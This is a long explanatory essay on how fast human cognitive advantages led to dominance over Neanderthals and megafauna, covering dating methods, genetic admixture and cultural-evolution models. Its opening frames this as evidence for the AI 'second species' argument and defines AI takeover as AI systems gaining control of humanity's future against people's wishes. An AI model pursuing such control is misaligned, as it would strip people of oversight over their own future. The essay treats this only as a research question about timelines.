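# How Fast Cognitive Advantage Has Turned into Ecological Dominance: Neanderthals, Megafauna and the Spread of Humans

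## The question, its terms and how ancient events are dated

Every person alive belongs to one species, *Homo sapiens*, which arose in Africa roughly 300,000 years ago. For most of its history, other kinds of humans were also alive. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans (a group that geneticists know mainly from DNA) lived in Asia, and small-bodied humans lived on a few islands in Southeast Asia. All of them have since disappeared as separate populations. Much of the world's megafauna (animals above about 45 kilograms) also disappeared, including giant marsupials in Australia, mammoths and ground sloths in the Americas, and the flightless moa in New Zealand. Farming and then industry gave people control of most of the habitable land. Archaeologists, geneticists and ecologists still disagree about how much of this people caused, how quickly it happened, and how much a difference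 in intelligence contributed.

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence care about this history because one of their best-known arguments relies on it. The second species argument holds that humans dominate other animals through superior cognition, so a more capable AI could come to dominate humans. Joe Carlsmith, in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), calls it the most succinct argument for AI risk, and also "very far from airtight logic". The argument doesn't specify how long this would take. A more capable species might displace a less capable one in a century or in a hundred thousand years, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone hoping to notice the process and respond.

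### Terms

A cognitive advantage is a greater ability to learn, plan, communicate or invent. An individual can have one, as an adult human does over a gorilla. A group can also have one because of what its members share and store, even if none of them is cleverer than their neighbours. Much of what they store is cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. An individual advantage should appear at the same time as the brains that produce it, whereas a collective one can grow for thousands of years without any change in people's brains, and can shrink if a population becomes small or isolated.

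A species has ecological dominance when it has more effect on whether and where other species live than they have on it, even if nobody intends this. Control is a stronger condition because it requires the power to deliberately decide what happens to others. One test for control is whether the dominant party could have chosen the opposite outcome. The first settlers of New Zealand could kill moa faster than moa could breed, but it is much less clear that scattered communities could have agreed to spare the last few. A modern government can fence off a reserve or breed a rare bird in captivity, so it has control, though a patchy sort. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes, would also require more than ecological dominance.

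### Three clocks

"How long did humans take to become dominant?" has several reasonable answers, depending on when the clock starts and stops.

The expansion clock measures the time from the appearance of a capability to the spread of the people who have it. For *Homo sapiens* this was very long, since people with more or less modern skeletons lived in Africa well over 100,000 years before the lasting spread across Eurasia. The regional clock measures the time from people's arrival in a place to their effect on the humans or animals already there. This took a century or two for the moa and perhaps more than ten thousand years for the giant animals of Australia. The planetary clock measures the time from regional effects like these to control of the whole planet, which took tens of thousands of years.

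People can accurately cite the same species as a slow precedent by using the expansion clock, or as a fast one by using the regional clock on an island. The expansion clock also has the vaguest starting point, because the ability to plan does not fossilise and researchers have to infer it from surviving evidence such as skulls and stone tools.

### Radiocarbon

Each lag is the difference between two dates, so an error in either date carries over to the lag. Most of the dates for the last 50,000 years or so come from radiocarbon. Living things take in carbon, including a tiny amount of radioactive carbon-14. When they die, they stop taking it in, and half of the remaining carbon-14 decays every 5,730 years or so. Laboratories count the carbon-14 atoms that are left to estimate when the organism died. After 50,000 years, only about 0.24% of the original amount remains. Herrando-Pérez (2021),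 in *Bone need not remain an elephant in the room for radiocarbon dating*, puts the practical limit of the method at about 48,000 years and the technical limit at 55,000 to 57,000.

Near that limit a trace of modern carbon does enormous damage. Take a 50,000-year-old bone in which 1% of the carbon is modern, perhaps from soil acids or a museum's glue. Its carbon-14 content, relative to a living animal, is

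0.99 × 0.0024 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0124

and the age that corresponds to this is −8,267 × ln(0.0124), or about 36,000 years. (The constant 8,267 is the half-life divided by ln 2.) Four-fifths of the carbon-14 in the sample came from the contaminant. Indeed, with 1% modern carbon no bone of any age can read much above 38,000 years. Contamination with very old carbon does far less harm, since 1% of carbon with no carbon-14 left adds only about 80 years. So errors near the limit run mostly in one direction, towards dates that are too young.

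Counting the carbon atoms in a sample doesn't show whether they came from the bone or from contamination. Herrando-Pérez's *Ancient bones* (ConservationBytes, 2021) compares this to counting white beans in a bag without knowing which farm grew them. Laboratories therefore clean the sample first by extracting collagen, the main protein in bone, and many then filter out small molecules, which are more likely to be contaminants. The strictest method isolates a single amino acid, hydroxyproline, that is almost unique to collagen. *The Chronological Factor in Understanding the Middle and Upper Paleolithic of Eurasia* (Douka and Higham, 2017) describes a skeleton from Kostenki in Russia that was dated to roughly 3,700, 4,700 and 13,600 years in three earlier attempts, and to 33,250 years using hydroxyproline. When Higham and colleagues redated whole sites using the filtering method, they found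 that between 70% and 100% of the older results were inaccurate. The reliability of a date for a late Neanderthal or an early campsite therefore depends partly on how the laboratory cleaned the bone.

Raw radiocarbon years also need converting to calendar years, because the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens and Neanderthals* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) reports that the radiocarbon clock ran almost twice as fast as calendar time between about 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, probably because carbon-14 production surged as the Earth's magnetic field weakened. The calibration curve that researchers adopted in 2020 corrects for this, but earlier curves did not, so some events from those millennia are now dated closer together than in older books.

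### Sediment and DNA

Luminescence dating reaches further back than radiocarbon. Buried grains of quartz and feldspar slowly store energy from the natural radioactivity around them, and sunlight releases it. Dividing the stored dose by the yearly dose gives the time since sunlight last reached the grains. Douka and Higham give a routine range of up to 200,000 years, though the limit varies from place to place. Because the method dates the sand around a bone or tool, it is less reliable where water or burrowing animals have moved things between layers. Errors of a few thousand years are common at an age of 50,000. Luminescence is still a valuable check on radiocarbon. At La Roche-Cotard, a cave in France, filtered bone samples gave radiocarbon ages clustered around 40,000 years, but luminescence showed that the layers were older. *The earliest unambiguous Neanderthal engravings on cave walls*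 leaves those radiocarbon ages out of its chronology.

Geneticists can date admixture, the interbreeding that leaves DNA of one population in another, from the length of those stretches of DNA. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has one full set of chromosomes from each. When that child's descendants form eggs and sperm, paired chromosomes swap pieces, and the Neanderthal stretches get shorter with every generation. If the interbreeding happened in a single burst *t* generations ago, the average stretch is 1/*t* morgans long (Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter, 2021, *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*). A morgan is the length of chromosome over which one swap happens per generation, on average. The average stretch is 1.25 hundredths of a morgan after 80 generations and about 0.07 hundredths after 1,500.

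Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, applied this method to bones from Ranis in Germany. From the lengths of the segments, they inferred that the Ranis people lived 56 to 98 generations after the interbreeding, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years a generation. They added this interval to the radiocarbon date of one of the men, which put the interbreeding between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. An error in the radiocarbon date would therefore have shifted the whole estimate. DNA can also help date bones when radiocarbon fails. One attempt to radiocarbon date a woman's skull from Zlatý kůň in Czechia gave around 19,000 years, Gizmodo reported, apparently because someone had once repaired the skull with cattle glue. Sümer and colleagues found that she was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of the Ranis people,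 and so lived about 45,000 years ago.

The method is poor at estimating how long interbreeding lasted. In simulations with 10,000 DNA segments from living people, Iasi and colleagues could not confidently distinguish a single burst of interbreeding from a prolonged period unless that period lasted around 1,000 generations. With DNA from people who lived only 50 generations after the interbreeding ended, a period of 40 to 60 generations was long enough to distinguish from a single burst. A date from living people's DNA is therefore an average over a period of unknown length. It also marks a time when two populations were in contact, which may be long after one arrived and long before the other disappeared.

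### First and last appearances

Even perfectly accurate dates would not show exactly when a species died out or when humans arrived. Fossils are a minute sample of the animals that lived, so the chance of finding the very last mammoth is close to zero. The last known fossil is therefore older than the last individual, a bias that palaeontologists call the Signor–Lipps effect. Likewise, the earliest known campsite is younger than the first arrival. Both errors shorten the apparent overlap between newcomers and the population they met, and a short overlap can be missing from the record entirely.

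Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, measured the effect in a simulation in which a founding group of 100 people multiplied and hunted one prey species to extinction in 514 years. Surovell then drew 30 dates at random from the simulated campsites and 30 from the simulated fossils, allowing for older remains being less likely to survive. The oldest campsite typically dated to 486 years after the true arrival, while the youngest fossil dated to only 58 years before the true extinction. The arrival error was larger because people were scarcest just after they arrived, whereas prey remained plentiful until shortly before extinction. In 57% of runs, the prey appeared to have died out before anyone arrived. Even with 500 dates of each kind, the estimated arrival was 179 years too late.

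Surovell concludes that newcomers can go undetected by archaeologists for centuries but are unlikely to do so for millennia. That seems right for a population growing at around 1% a year. A group that stayed very small could go undetected for longer, and the Ranis people, whose breeding population was only a few hundred, show that such groups existed.

Contamination with young carbon makes the last fossils of an extinct species look younger than they are, which lengthens the species' apparent overlap with humans. Surovell compiled dates for six extinct faunas, from Australian birds to Eurasian giant deer, and each set had a tail of dates younger than the main peak. Some of these younger dates may come from animals that did survive late, but others probably come from contaminated bones.

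Statistical corrections exist, but they rely on assumptions of their own. Djakovic and colleagues extrapolated from the spacing of the few oldest or youngest dates to estimate an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years in France and northern Spain. Another method, which *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* adapts for use across a map, originally assumed that the true ages are spread evenly over the period. If Surovell's simulation is realistic, fossils are instead concentrated before the extinction and campsites are sparse after the arrival, so assuming an even spread would date both events somewhat too late.

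### Two calculations

Simple arithmetic helps in judging whether a lag is surprising. Suppose two human populations share a region and one outgrows the other by a fraction *s* per generation. After *t* generations, the ratio of its numbers to the other's has grown by a factor of exp(*s* × *t*). Going from 1:100 to 100:1 is a 10,000-fold change, which takes ln(10,000)/*s*, or about 9.21/*s*, generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 23,000 years (920 generations) if *s* is 1% and 2,300 years (92 generations) if *s* is 10%. In both cases, the faster-growing population takes half of that time to reach equal numbers.

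A 1% edge means 101 surviving children in one population for every 100 in the other, a difference no excavation could detect. By the same formula, a replacement that took 2,000 years needs an edge of about 11.5% per generation. But *s* combines everything that affects births and deaths. Better planning and resistance to a disease would both raise it, so a fast replacement is evidence of a large demographic advantage and only indirectly of a cognitive one. The calculation assumes that *s* stays constant, that the two populations mix freely across the region without interbreeding, that no newcomers arrive, and that chance effects average out. The last assumption fails for small bands, which can die out in one bad winter whatever their average advantage.

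If the share of a herd that hunters kill each year is 2 percentage points above the herd's maximum growth rate, the herd shrinks by 2% a year. A herd of 10,000 would fall to one animal in ln(10,000)/0.02, or about 460 years. For a slow-breeding species that can grow by at most 5% a year, this requires killing only 7% of the herd annually, or about one animal in fourteen. The calculation assumes that hunters keep finding the same share of the herd however rare it becomes, and that the animals have no refuge and never learn to avoid the hunters.

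Surovell's simulation instead assumes that each person kills a fixed number of animals a year (0.75 on average) for as long as any remain. The herd starts at 100,000 and can grow by up to 14% a year, while the human population grows by up to 1% a year towards a ceiling of 10,000. The herd dies out after 514 years, close to the 460 above, or after 170 if the human population can grow by 3.5% a year. But the decline follows a very different course. With a constant share killed each year, half the herd is gone within 35 years and a few animals survive for centuries. In the 514-year case, Surovell's equations leave roughly two-thirds of the herd alive 70 years before the end. The herd collapses once about 4,700 people are killing more than 3,500 animals a year, the most that it can replace.

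Surovell also varied the model's settings at random 10,000 times, and the prey died out in 99.1% of runs. This is weak evidence that hunters wiped out their prey in any particular place, because the simulated people keep hunting prey however scarce it becomes and the simulated prey has no refuge.

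## Africa: modern people long before the expansion

The longest delay before expansion in the human record occurred inside Africa. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and date to about 300,000 years ago. According to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, these people had faces much like ours and brains within today's size range, but their braincases were longer and less round. People outside Africa trace most of their ancestry to a small population that left only about 50,000 years ago. This gap of roughly 250,000 years, or 10,000 generations, is the obvious precedent for anyone who expects AI to take over slowly.

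Researchers still disagree about when the gap ended. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) traces nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in modern humans to one shared period of interbreeding between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, which is easiest to explain if the ancestors of today's non-Africans still lived close together then. *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul* dates the main exit from Africa to about 70,000 years ago, based on the branching of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Archaeologists can't easily settle the matter because very few sites from the period are known in Arabia, which lies on the likely route. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* mentions only two dated sites from around 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. The earlier exit date would barely shorten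 such a long lag, but it would rule out any explanation that relies on changes after that date.

### The early exits

*Homo sapiens* left Africa several times before the migration that lasted. The oldest candidate for an early exit is a partial skull from Apidima in Greece that may be more than 210,000 years old. *New Middle Pleistocene Hominin Dental Remains From Velika Balanica, Serbia* treats it as possible evidence of our species, and dates a Neanderthal from the same site to around 170,000 years ago. The evidence from Misliya Cave in Israel is firmer, and *On holes and strings* dates the *Homo sapiens* remains there to between 194,000 and 177,000 years ago. Later groups lived at the Israeli caves of Skhul and Qafzeh. The people at Skhul had shell beads between 135,000 and 100,000 years ago, and those at Qafzeh strung shells with natural holes.

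Archaeologists have often regarded Skhul and Qafzeh as evidence of a failed excursion that ended just outside Africa. *Directional changes in Levallois core technologies* argues for a much larger expansion, citing a roughly 90,000-year-old fossil and 120,000-year-old human footprints from Arabia. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* also lists a human presence in China 100,000 to 80,000 years ago. But Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, note that none of these early migrants left detectable ancestry in today's non-African populations.

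In the Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean, Neanderthals came after *Homo sapiens*. *Nubian Levallois technology associated with southernmost Neanderthals* places *Homo sapiens* there from 130,000 to 71,000 years ago, Neanderthals from about 71,000, when the climate cooled, and *Homo sapiens* again from about 50,000. Nobody knows whether the Neanderthals drove *Homo sapiens* out or moved into empty land. *Long-term ecological stability in the Pleistocene central Levantine corridor* infers from isotopes in animal teeth that habitats in Lebanon were fairly stable over the long term, which is weak evidence against a collapse of the food supply. Either way, *Homo sapiens* already had large brains and bead necklaces but did not keep a region where Neanderthals could live.

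The long delay is odd given the growth formula from the previous section. With an advantage of only 0.1% per generation, a population outnumbered 100 to 1 would outnumber its rival 100 to 1 after 9,210 generations, or about 230,000 years. If the people of Jebel Irhoud had held that advantage over Neanderthals, and the two populations had mixed freely, the replacement would have been over by 70,000 years ago. So either the two populations rarely met, or *Homo sapiens* had no steady advantage outside Africa. Both are probably partly true, since the Sahara and Arabia were often too dry to cross.

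### What the early encounters left in Neanderthal DNA

The two populations did sometimes meet. In *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*, Li, Comi and colleagues looked for places in Neanderthal genomes where the copies from the mother and father differ unusually often. Neanderthals had little genetic variety, so a stretch of DNA from a more varied population stands out. Modern human DNA made up 2.5% of the genome of a Neanderthal from Croatia and 3.7% of the genome of one from the Altai Mountains of Siberia. According to Smithsonian magazine, the team dated two periods of interbreeding to 250,000 to 200,000 and 120,000 to 100,000 years ago. The later period overlaps with when the people of Skhul and Qafzeh lived.

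The estimated share varies with the method. Hawks, in *Tracing the signature of African-to-Neandertal gene flow*, describes an analysis that put it at about 6%, inherited from African populations that lived around 250,000 years ago. According to the University of Pennsylvania (2023), the lineage that contributed this DNA is now extinct.

*A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) reports further support for interbreeding around 200,000 years ago, from the genome of a Neanderthal man who lived about 110,000 years ago. His two sets of chromosomes differed at only 1.2 positions in every 10,000, compared with 6 to 8 in early modern humans, and the team infer that he came from a population of fewer than 50. The Altai is a long way from Africa, and Neanderthals further west lived in larger groups. But if some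 Neanderthal populations were this small and inbred, it is more striking that Neanderthals outlasted every early group of modern humans that left Africa.

Reich (2026), in *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins*, proposes instead that people with a new way of shaping stone, the Levallois technique, expanded into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago and absorbed so many locals that their descendants became Neanderthals. This would explain why later Neanderthals had mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes from the modern human lineage, even though only about 5% of the rest of their genome came from it. If each of these two had a 5% chance of spreading to everyone by luck, the chance of both doing so would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

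Reich tested the idea in a simulation of 400 local populations on a grid, where each patch of land could support 20 locals or 40 newcomers. The newcomers at the front are outnumbered and take local mates, so they carry more local DNA with every step forward. By the end, everyone belongs to the newcomers' group, but few of the newcomers' genes remain. To match the real data, the newcomers' mitochondrial DNA has to survive, which it does only if it gives its carriers an advantage of at least about 5%. Reich presents the simulation as a demonstration that such a history is feasible. Even as a hypothesis, it is a reason not to measure a population's success by its share of later DNA.

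### A late change in the brain

The archaeologist Richard Klein has long argued that the delay ended with a mutation around 50,000 years ago that reorganised the brain, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. The Eurasian record changes abruptly at about that time. *Chronology of Ksar Akil (Lebanon) and Implications for the Colonization of Europe* describes new kinds of blade tools, some bone and antler implements, and the sudden appearance of shell ornaments around 45,000 years ago.

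The same kinds of behaviour are much older in Africa. *On holes and strings* dates shell beads from Contrebandiers in Morocco to about 115,000 years ago, and Hallett and colleagues point out that complex weapons also have a long history on the continent. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago would have been unlikely to spread to everyone alive today, because some African populations had begun to separate well over 100,000 years ago. Klein's abrupt change therefore looks more like the result of people arriving in Eurasia than of a change in human cognition.

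A slower biological change is harder to dismiss. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz measured the inside of fossil braincases and found that human brains became rounder over time, reaching their present range of shapes only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, long after they had reached their present size. *The shape of the human language-ready brain* explains that the brain becomes rounder mostly in the first year of life, as the parietal areas (towards the top and back of the brain) and the cerebellum expand, and connects this growth pattern with language. The timing fits an expansion 50,000 years ago, but a 65,000-year window would fit many other dates too. There is also no direct evidence that a rounder brain improves planning or speech.

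### Slow accumulation

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks published the best-known reply to Klein, *The revolution that wasn't*, in 2000. They showed that the supposed signs of modern behaviour, such as bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange, appeared in Africa at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. On this view, people had the capacity early but took a long time to build up the skills. The skills accumulated unevenly, and Hallett and colleagues describe long periods of little change in Africa, broken by short bursts of invention in particular regions.

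In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to work out when cumulative culture began. They counted the steps in 62 stone toolmaking sequences from the past 3.3 million years and compared them with sequences that other primates, untrained people and random flaking can produce, which have about six steps at most. The ancient sequences stayed within that range until 1.8 million years ago. They had four to seven steps over the next 1.2 million years, and five to 18 after 600,000 years ago.

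Other evidence gives a similar date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest cumulative culture between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, because experiments suggest that people today could not learn some toolmaking methods of that period alone or just by watching. Complexity can be measured by how steps depend on one another as well as by how many there are. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* finds six nested levels in a late Acheulean (handaxe-era) method of striking flakes, compared with four in the much older Oldowan method. *Complexity and technological evolution* cautions that some standard evidence for growing complexity shows only that discoveries multiplied, or that inventors built on earlier devices.

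If cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, it is twice as old as *Homo sapiens*, and Neanderthals probably had it too. Its existence alone can't explain why one population eventually spread so far. That spread might instead have depended on how quickly people accumulated skills and how often they lost them.

### Population size and lost skills

Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that both depend on how many people learn from one another. His test case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than people on the mainland. Henrich argued that a few thousand isolated people could lose difficult skills without any change in their intelligence.

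In the model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies fall short of the original, by an amount that depends on α, but copies also vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a lucky few turn out better. With *N* learners, the average skill changes each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

A larger population has more chances of producing an unusually good copy for the next generation to imitate. Skill holds steady when this expression is zero, which gives a critical population size of

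*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

A skill needs a population of 83 to survive when α/β is 5, about 620 when it is 7, and about 4,550 when it is 9. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep most of its simple techniques and slowly lose its hardest ones. The very long survival of basic stone flaking fits this pattern. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that people had ever forgotten how to make stone tools.

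Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to many groups linked by migration. In their simulations, denser or better connected groups could maintain more complex skills, much as a single large population could. They used genetic data to estimate past population densities, and concluded that Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, around 45,000 years ago, was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been when modern behaviour first appeared there. This would explain why beads and other innovations came and went in Africa without any change in people's brains. But estimates of ancient population size from DNA are rough. People who invent better tools can also feed more children, so innovation may have caused population growth instead.

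*Greater than the sum of its parts?* models how population size and cultural knowledge affect each other. Separate groups invent things, migrants combine these inventions, and some of the combinations let the land support more people. Small differences in population size then have disproportionately large effects on how much a population knows. This kind of feedback could produce a very long delay followed by a rapid spread, without any sharp change in individual ability.

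The evidence from recorded societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools among 40 farming and herding groups, but they acknowledge that other tests have given conflicting results. In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected population size as an explanation for the prehistoric cases. They argued that hunter-gatherer toolkits vary more with environmental risk than with population size. They also objected to the assumption that learners seek out the best expert, since children in many societies learn mainly from their parents. Tasmania does not clearly support Henrich's argument either. Much of the supposed loss comes from comparing Tasmanian toolkits with much later ones from the mainland, and giving up fish may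 have been a sensible choice where seals and shellfish were plentiful.

A headcount may be the wrong measure anyway. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that when many people learn from one teacher, the population behaves as if it were much smaller. To test the hypothesis properly, archaeologists would need evidence they don't have about who learned from whom 100,000 years ago. The hypothesis remains a plausible explanation of the delay, but its direct support is weak.

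### A wider range of habitats

Hallett and colleagues studied where people lived, which the African record shows more directly. They collected 479 dated layers from archaeological sites across Africa, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, and matched each with the simulated climate and vegetation of its time and place. They then compared two statistical models. One held people's tolerance for different conditions constant, so that their range could shift only when the climate did. The other let those tolerances change over time. Because older sites are scarcer, the team randomly thinned out the younger ones so that each period had the same number, and repeated the analysis with 100 different random selections. The model with changing tolerances fitted clearly better in 91 of the 100 runs.

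From about 70,000 years ago, people made increasing use of the forests of West and Central Africa and, eventually, of the dry lands of the Sahara and Sahel. This expansion peaked around 50,000 years ago. On this account, the people who then left Africa could already cope with many kinds of habitat, which earlier travellers perhaps could not. Hallett and colleagues see no sign that one invention or a sudden jump in cognition was responsible. However, *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* proposes that very small stone tools were a shared technology that identifies the people who spread across southern Asia and replaced those already there.

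The habitat study is the best evidence so far that something changed before the lasting exit from Africa, but its data are sparsest in a crucial period, before 78,000 years ago. No time slice from that period has more than eight dated layers on average, and the analysis reduces the later slices to match. Only two data points come from tropical rainforest. If the main exit took place 70,000 years ago, as the mitochondrial dates suggest, the habitat change had barely begun by then.

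Flexibility alone can't explain ecological dominance either. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, spread widely but did not become dominant. *Climate effects on archaic human habitats and species successions* describes it as a flexible generalist that survived for more than a million years, with a larger suitable range than any other ancient human in its model.

A wetter climate probably opened the way out of Africa for the early exits. *150,000-year palaeoclimate record from northern Ethiopia supports early, multiple dispersals* identifies stable wet periods in Ethiopia at around 150,000 to 144,000, 125,000 to 93,000, 82,000 to 73,000 and 42,000 to 34,000 years ago. The second of these covers much of the time when people lived at Skhul and Qafzeh. But the people who left in these early exits failed to establish themselves, and the lasting exit is usually dated to the long interval between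 the last two wet periods, when conditions in Ethiopia were apparently less favourable.

This points to a change in the people, and the early beads and weapons suggest it was more likely a change in shared knowledge and contact than in individual intelligence. *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa* describes one way this might have happened. Symbolic objects and complex tools were most common on the southern coast between 100,000 and 70,000 years ago, and mitochondrial DNA indicates that people moved from there to eastern Africa soon afterwards, just before the exit from Africa. They may have brought their skills with them, though DNA can only show that they moved.

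### Hominins and the large carnivores

Hominins, the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees, may have changed Africa's wildlife long before *Homo sapiens* existed. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, analysed 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species from the past four million years. Over that time, the extinction rate rose sharply for species heavier than 21 kilograms but stayed constant for smaller ones. Hominin brains meanwhile grew from under 500 cubic centimetres to around 1,500. A model that tied extinctions to brain size fitted the fossils far better than models based on temperature or rainfall.

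A model based on the loss of forest fitted about as well, because forest shrank almost in step with brain growth (*R*² = 0.87). To separate the two, Faurby and colleagues measured how the proportion of large carnivores varies with climate, forest and human activity in present-day Africa. They used these relationships to predict the past, and found that changes in climate and forest should have left the proportion nearly constant. In North America, where forest also declined but no hominins lived, large species rose from 34–37% of carnivores to 42–43%.

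The North American comparison is more convincing than the map of present-day Africa, which includes only the species that survived and so may be a poor guide to how the extinct ones would have responded. The estimated effect of forest also changes from slightly negative to slightly positive depending on the regression method.

Faurby and colleagues suggest that early hominins drove carnivores off their kills, because the effect seems to begin before hominins could hunt efficiently. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* accepts the link with brain size but argues, from the remains at early sites, that hominins caught small and medium-sized animals themselves rather than stealing them. Neither stealing nor hunting easily explains the whole decline. *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness* reports that the number of East African carnivore species peaked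 between 3.6 and 3.0 million years ago and then fell, at first mostly because fewer new species were appearing.

The evidence for an environmental cause is strongest for the herbivores. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* dates the start of their decline in eastern Africa to about five million years ago, when grassland was replacing woodland. Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026), in *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, modelled 396 species of African hoofed animals and elephants over 23 million years. Increasing dryness accounted for a threefold rise in extinction rates, and when they removed its effect, the model no longer predicted the losses. The largest species went extinct at somewhat lower rates than small ones, but they produced new species much more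 slowly, too slowly to replace those lost. If hominin hunters had been the main cause, large and slow-breeding animals should have had the highest extinction rates.

These results don't refute Faurby and colleagues, who studied carnivores and found no effect of local rainfall or water shortage. But fewer kinds of prey could have hurt large carnivores even without hominins, and two trends that run in one direction for four million years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. If growing brains were responsible, the process was extremely slow. It began when hominin brains were about a third of their present size, and *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* notes that sub-Saharan Africa had lost all its sabretooth cats long before *Homo sapiens* appeared.

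## Neanderthals: how long the replacement took

Neanderthals had lived in Europe for almost 400,000 years when *Homo sapiens* arrived, and they disappeared a few thousand years later. They left more bones, tools and DNA than any other humans that *Homo sapiens* replaced, so researchers can time this replacement better than the others. The estimate depends heavily on the area considered. The two populations were both in Europe for at least 5,000 years, or about 170 generations of 29 years. In France and northern Spain the overlap was probably 1,400 to 2,900 years, though nobody knows how long the two could share a single valley. In some regions the Neanderthals seem to have disappeared before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

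### The last Neanderthals

The standard date for the disappearance comes from *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Higham and colleagues, 2014). Higham's team dated 40 sites between Russia and Spain, using 196 radiocarbon dates according to Scientific American's *Neandertals Disappeared from Europe Earlier Than Thought*, and combined the dates with the order of the layers at each site. Their model puts the end of the Mousterian, the main stone tool industry of European Neanderthals, between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago. The team could not confirm the late dates from Spain, Portugal and Gibraltar, where some archaeologists had thought Neanderthals survived longest, and suspected contamination, according to the University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014).

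Higham and colleagues dated the arrival of *Homo sapiens* by the Uluzzian, a tool industry that appeared in Italy about 45,000 years ago, and calculated an overlap with Neanderthals of 2,600 to 5,400 years, or 90 to 186 generations. The evidence that *Homo sapiens* made Uluzzian tools is teeth from one Italian cave, Grotta del Cavallo. *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity* argues that the teeth have no secure connection with the tools, and that Neanderthals must have made the Uluzzian because no dated *Homo sapiens* bone in Europe was older than about 41,400 years. The doubts about the teeth still matter, but later finds have refuted the argument about dates.

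### Ranis and Mandrin

One of those finds comes from Ranis in Germany. *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago* (Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team reopened a 1930s trench and dug beneath a rock 1.7 metres thick that had stopped the original excavators. The team identified 13 human bones from the new dig and the old museum boxes, eight of them by their proteins. All 11 bones they tested for mitochondrial DNA came from *Homo sapiens*. The two layers that contained the tools date to between 47,500 and 43,260 years ago. People seem to have visited the cave only briefly, in a climate that at its coldest was 7 to 15 °C colder than today's.

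The bones also showed that Homo sapiens made the stone points at Ranis. Similar points occur across central and northwestern Europe as far as Britain, and some archaeologists had attributed them to Neanderthals. Most sites from this period contain tools but no human bones, so attributing the tools to the wrong population can shift thousands of years from one population's timeline to the other's.

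A more controversial find would nearly triple the estimated overlap. Excavators at Grotte Mandrin in southeastern France found a child's tooth that they attribute to *Homo sapiens*. *The three waves* dates the tooth's layer to between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago. Five later layers contain Mousterian tools and Neanderthal teeth, so on this account Neanderthals reoccupied the cave after *Homo sapiens* had lived there. If so, the two populations were both in Europe for up to 14,000 years, or about 480 generations.

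Mylopotamitaki and colleagues point out that nobody has dated the tooth directly or identified it from DNA. Researchers have also found no sign of *Homo sapiens* anywhere else in France for about the next 12,000 years. Even if the attribution is right, Mandrin is a poor starting point for timing the replacement. Sümer and colleagues infer from the date of the shared interbreeding that *Homo sapiens* living outside Africa more than about 50,000 years ago were not part of the population that gave rise to today's non-Africans. The people at Mandrin would have been another failed early group, like those at Skhul and Qafzeh.

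### Overlap within a region

The continental overlap is the time between the arrival of the first modern humans anywhere in Europe and the death of the last Neanderthals there. It could be 5,000 years long even if the two groups never met. Regional estimates are shorter and are better evidence of what happened when the two groups were near each other.

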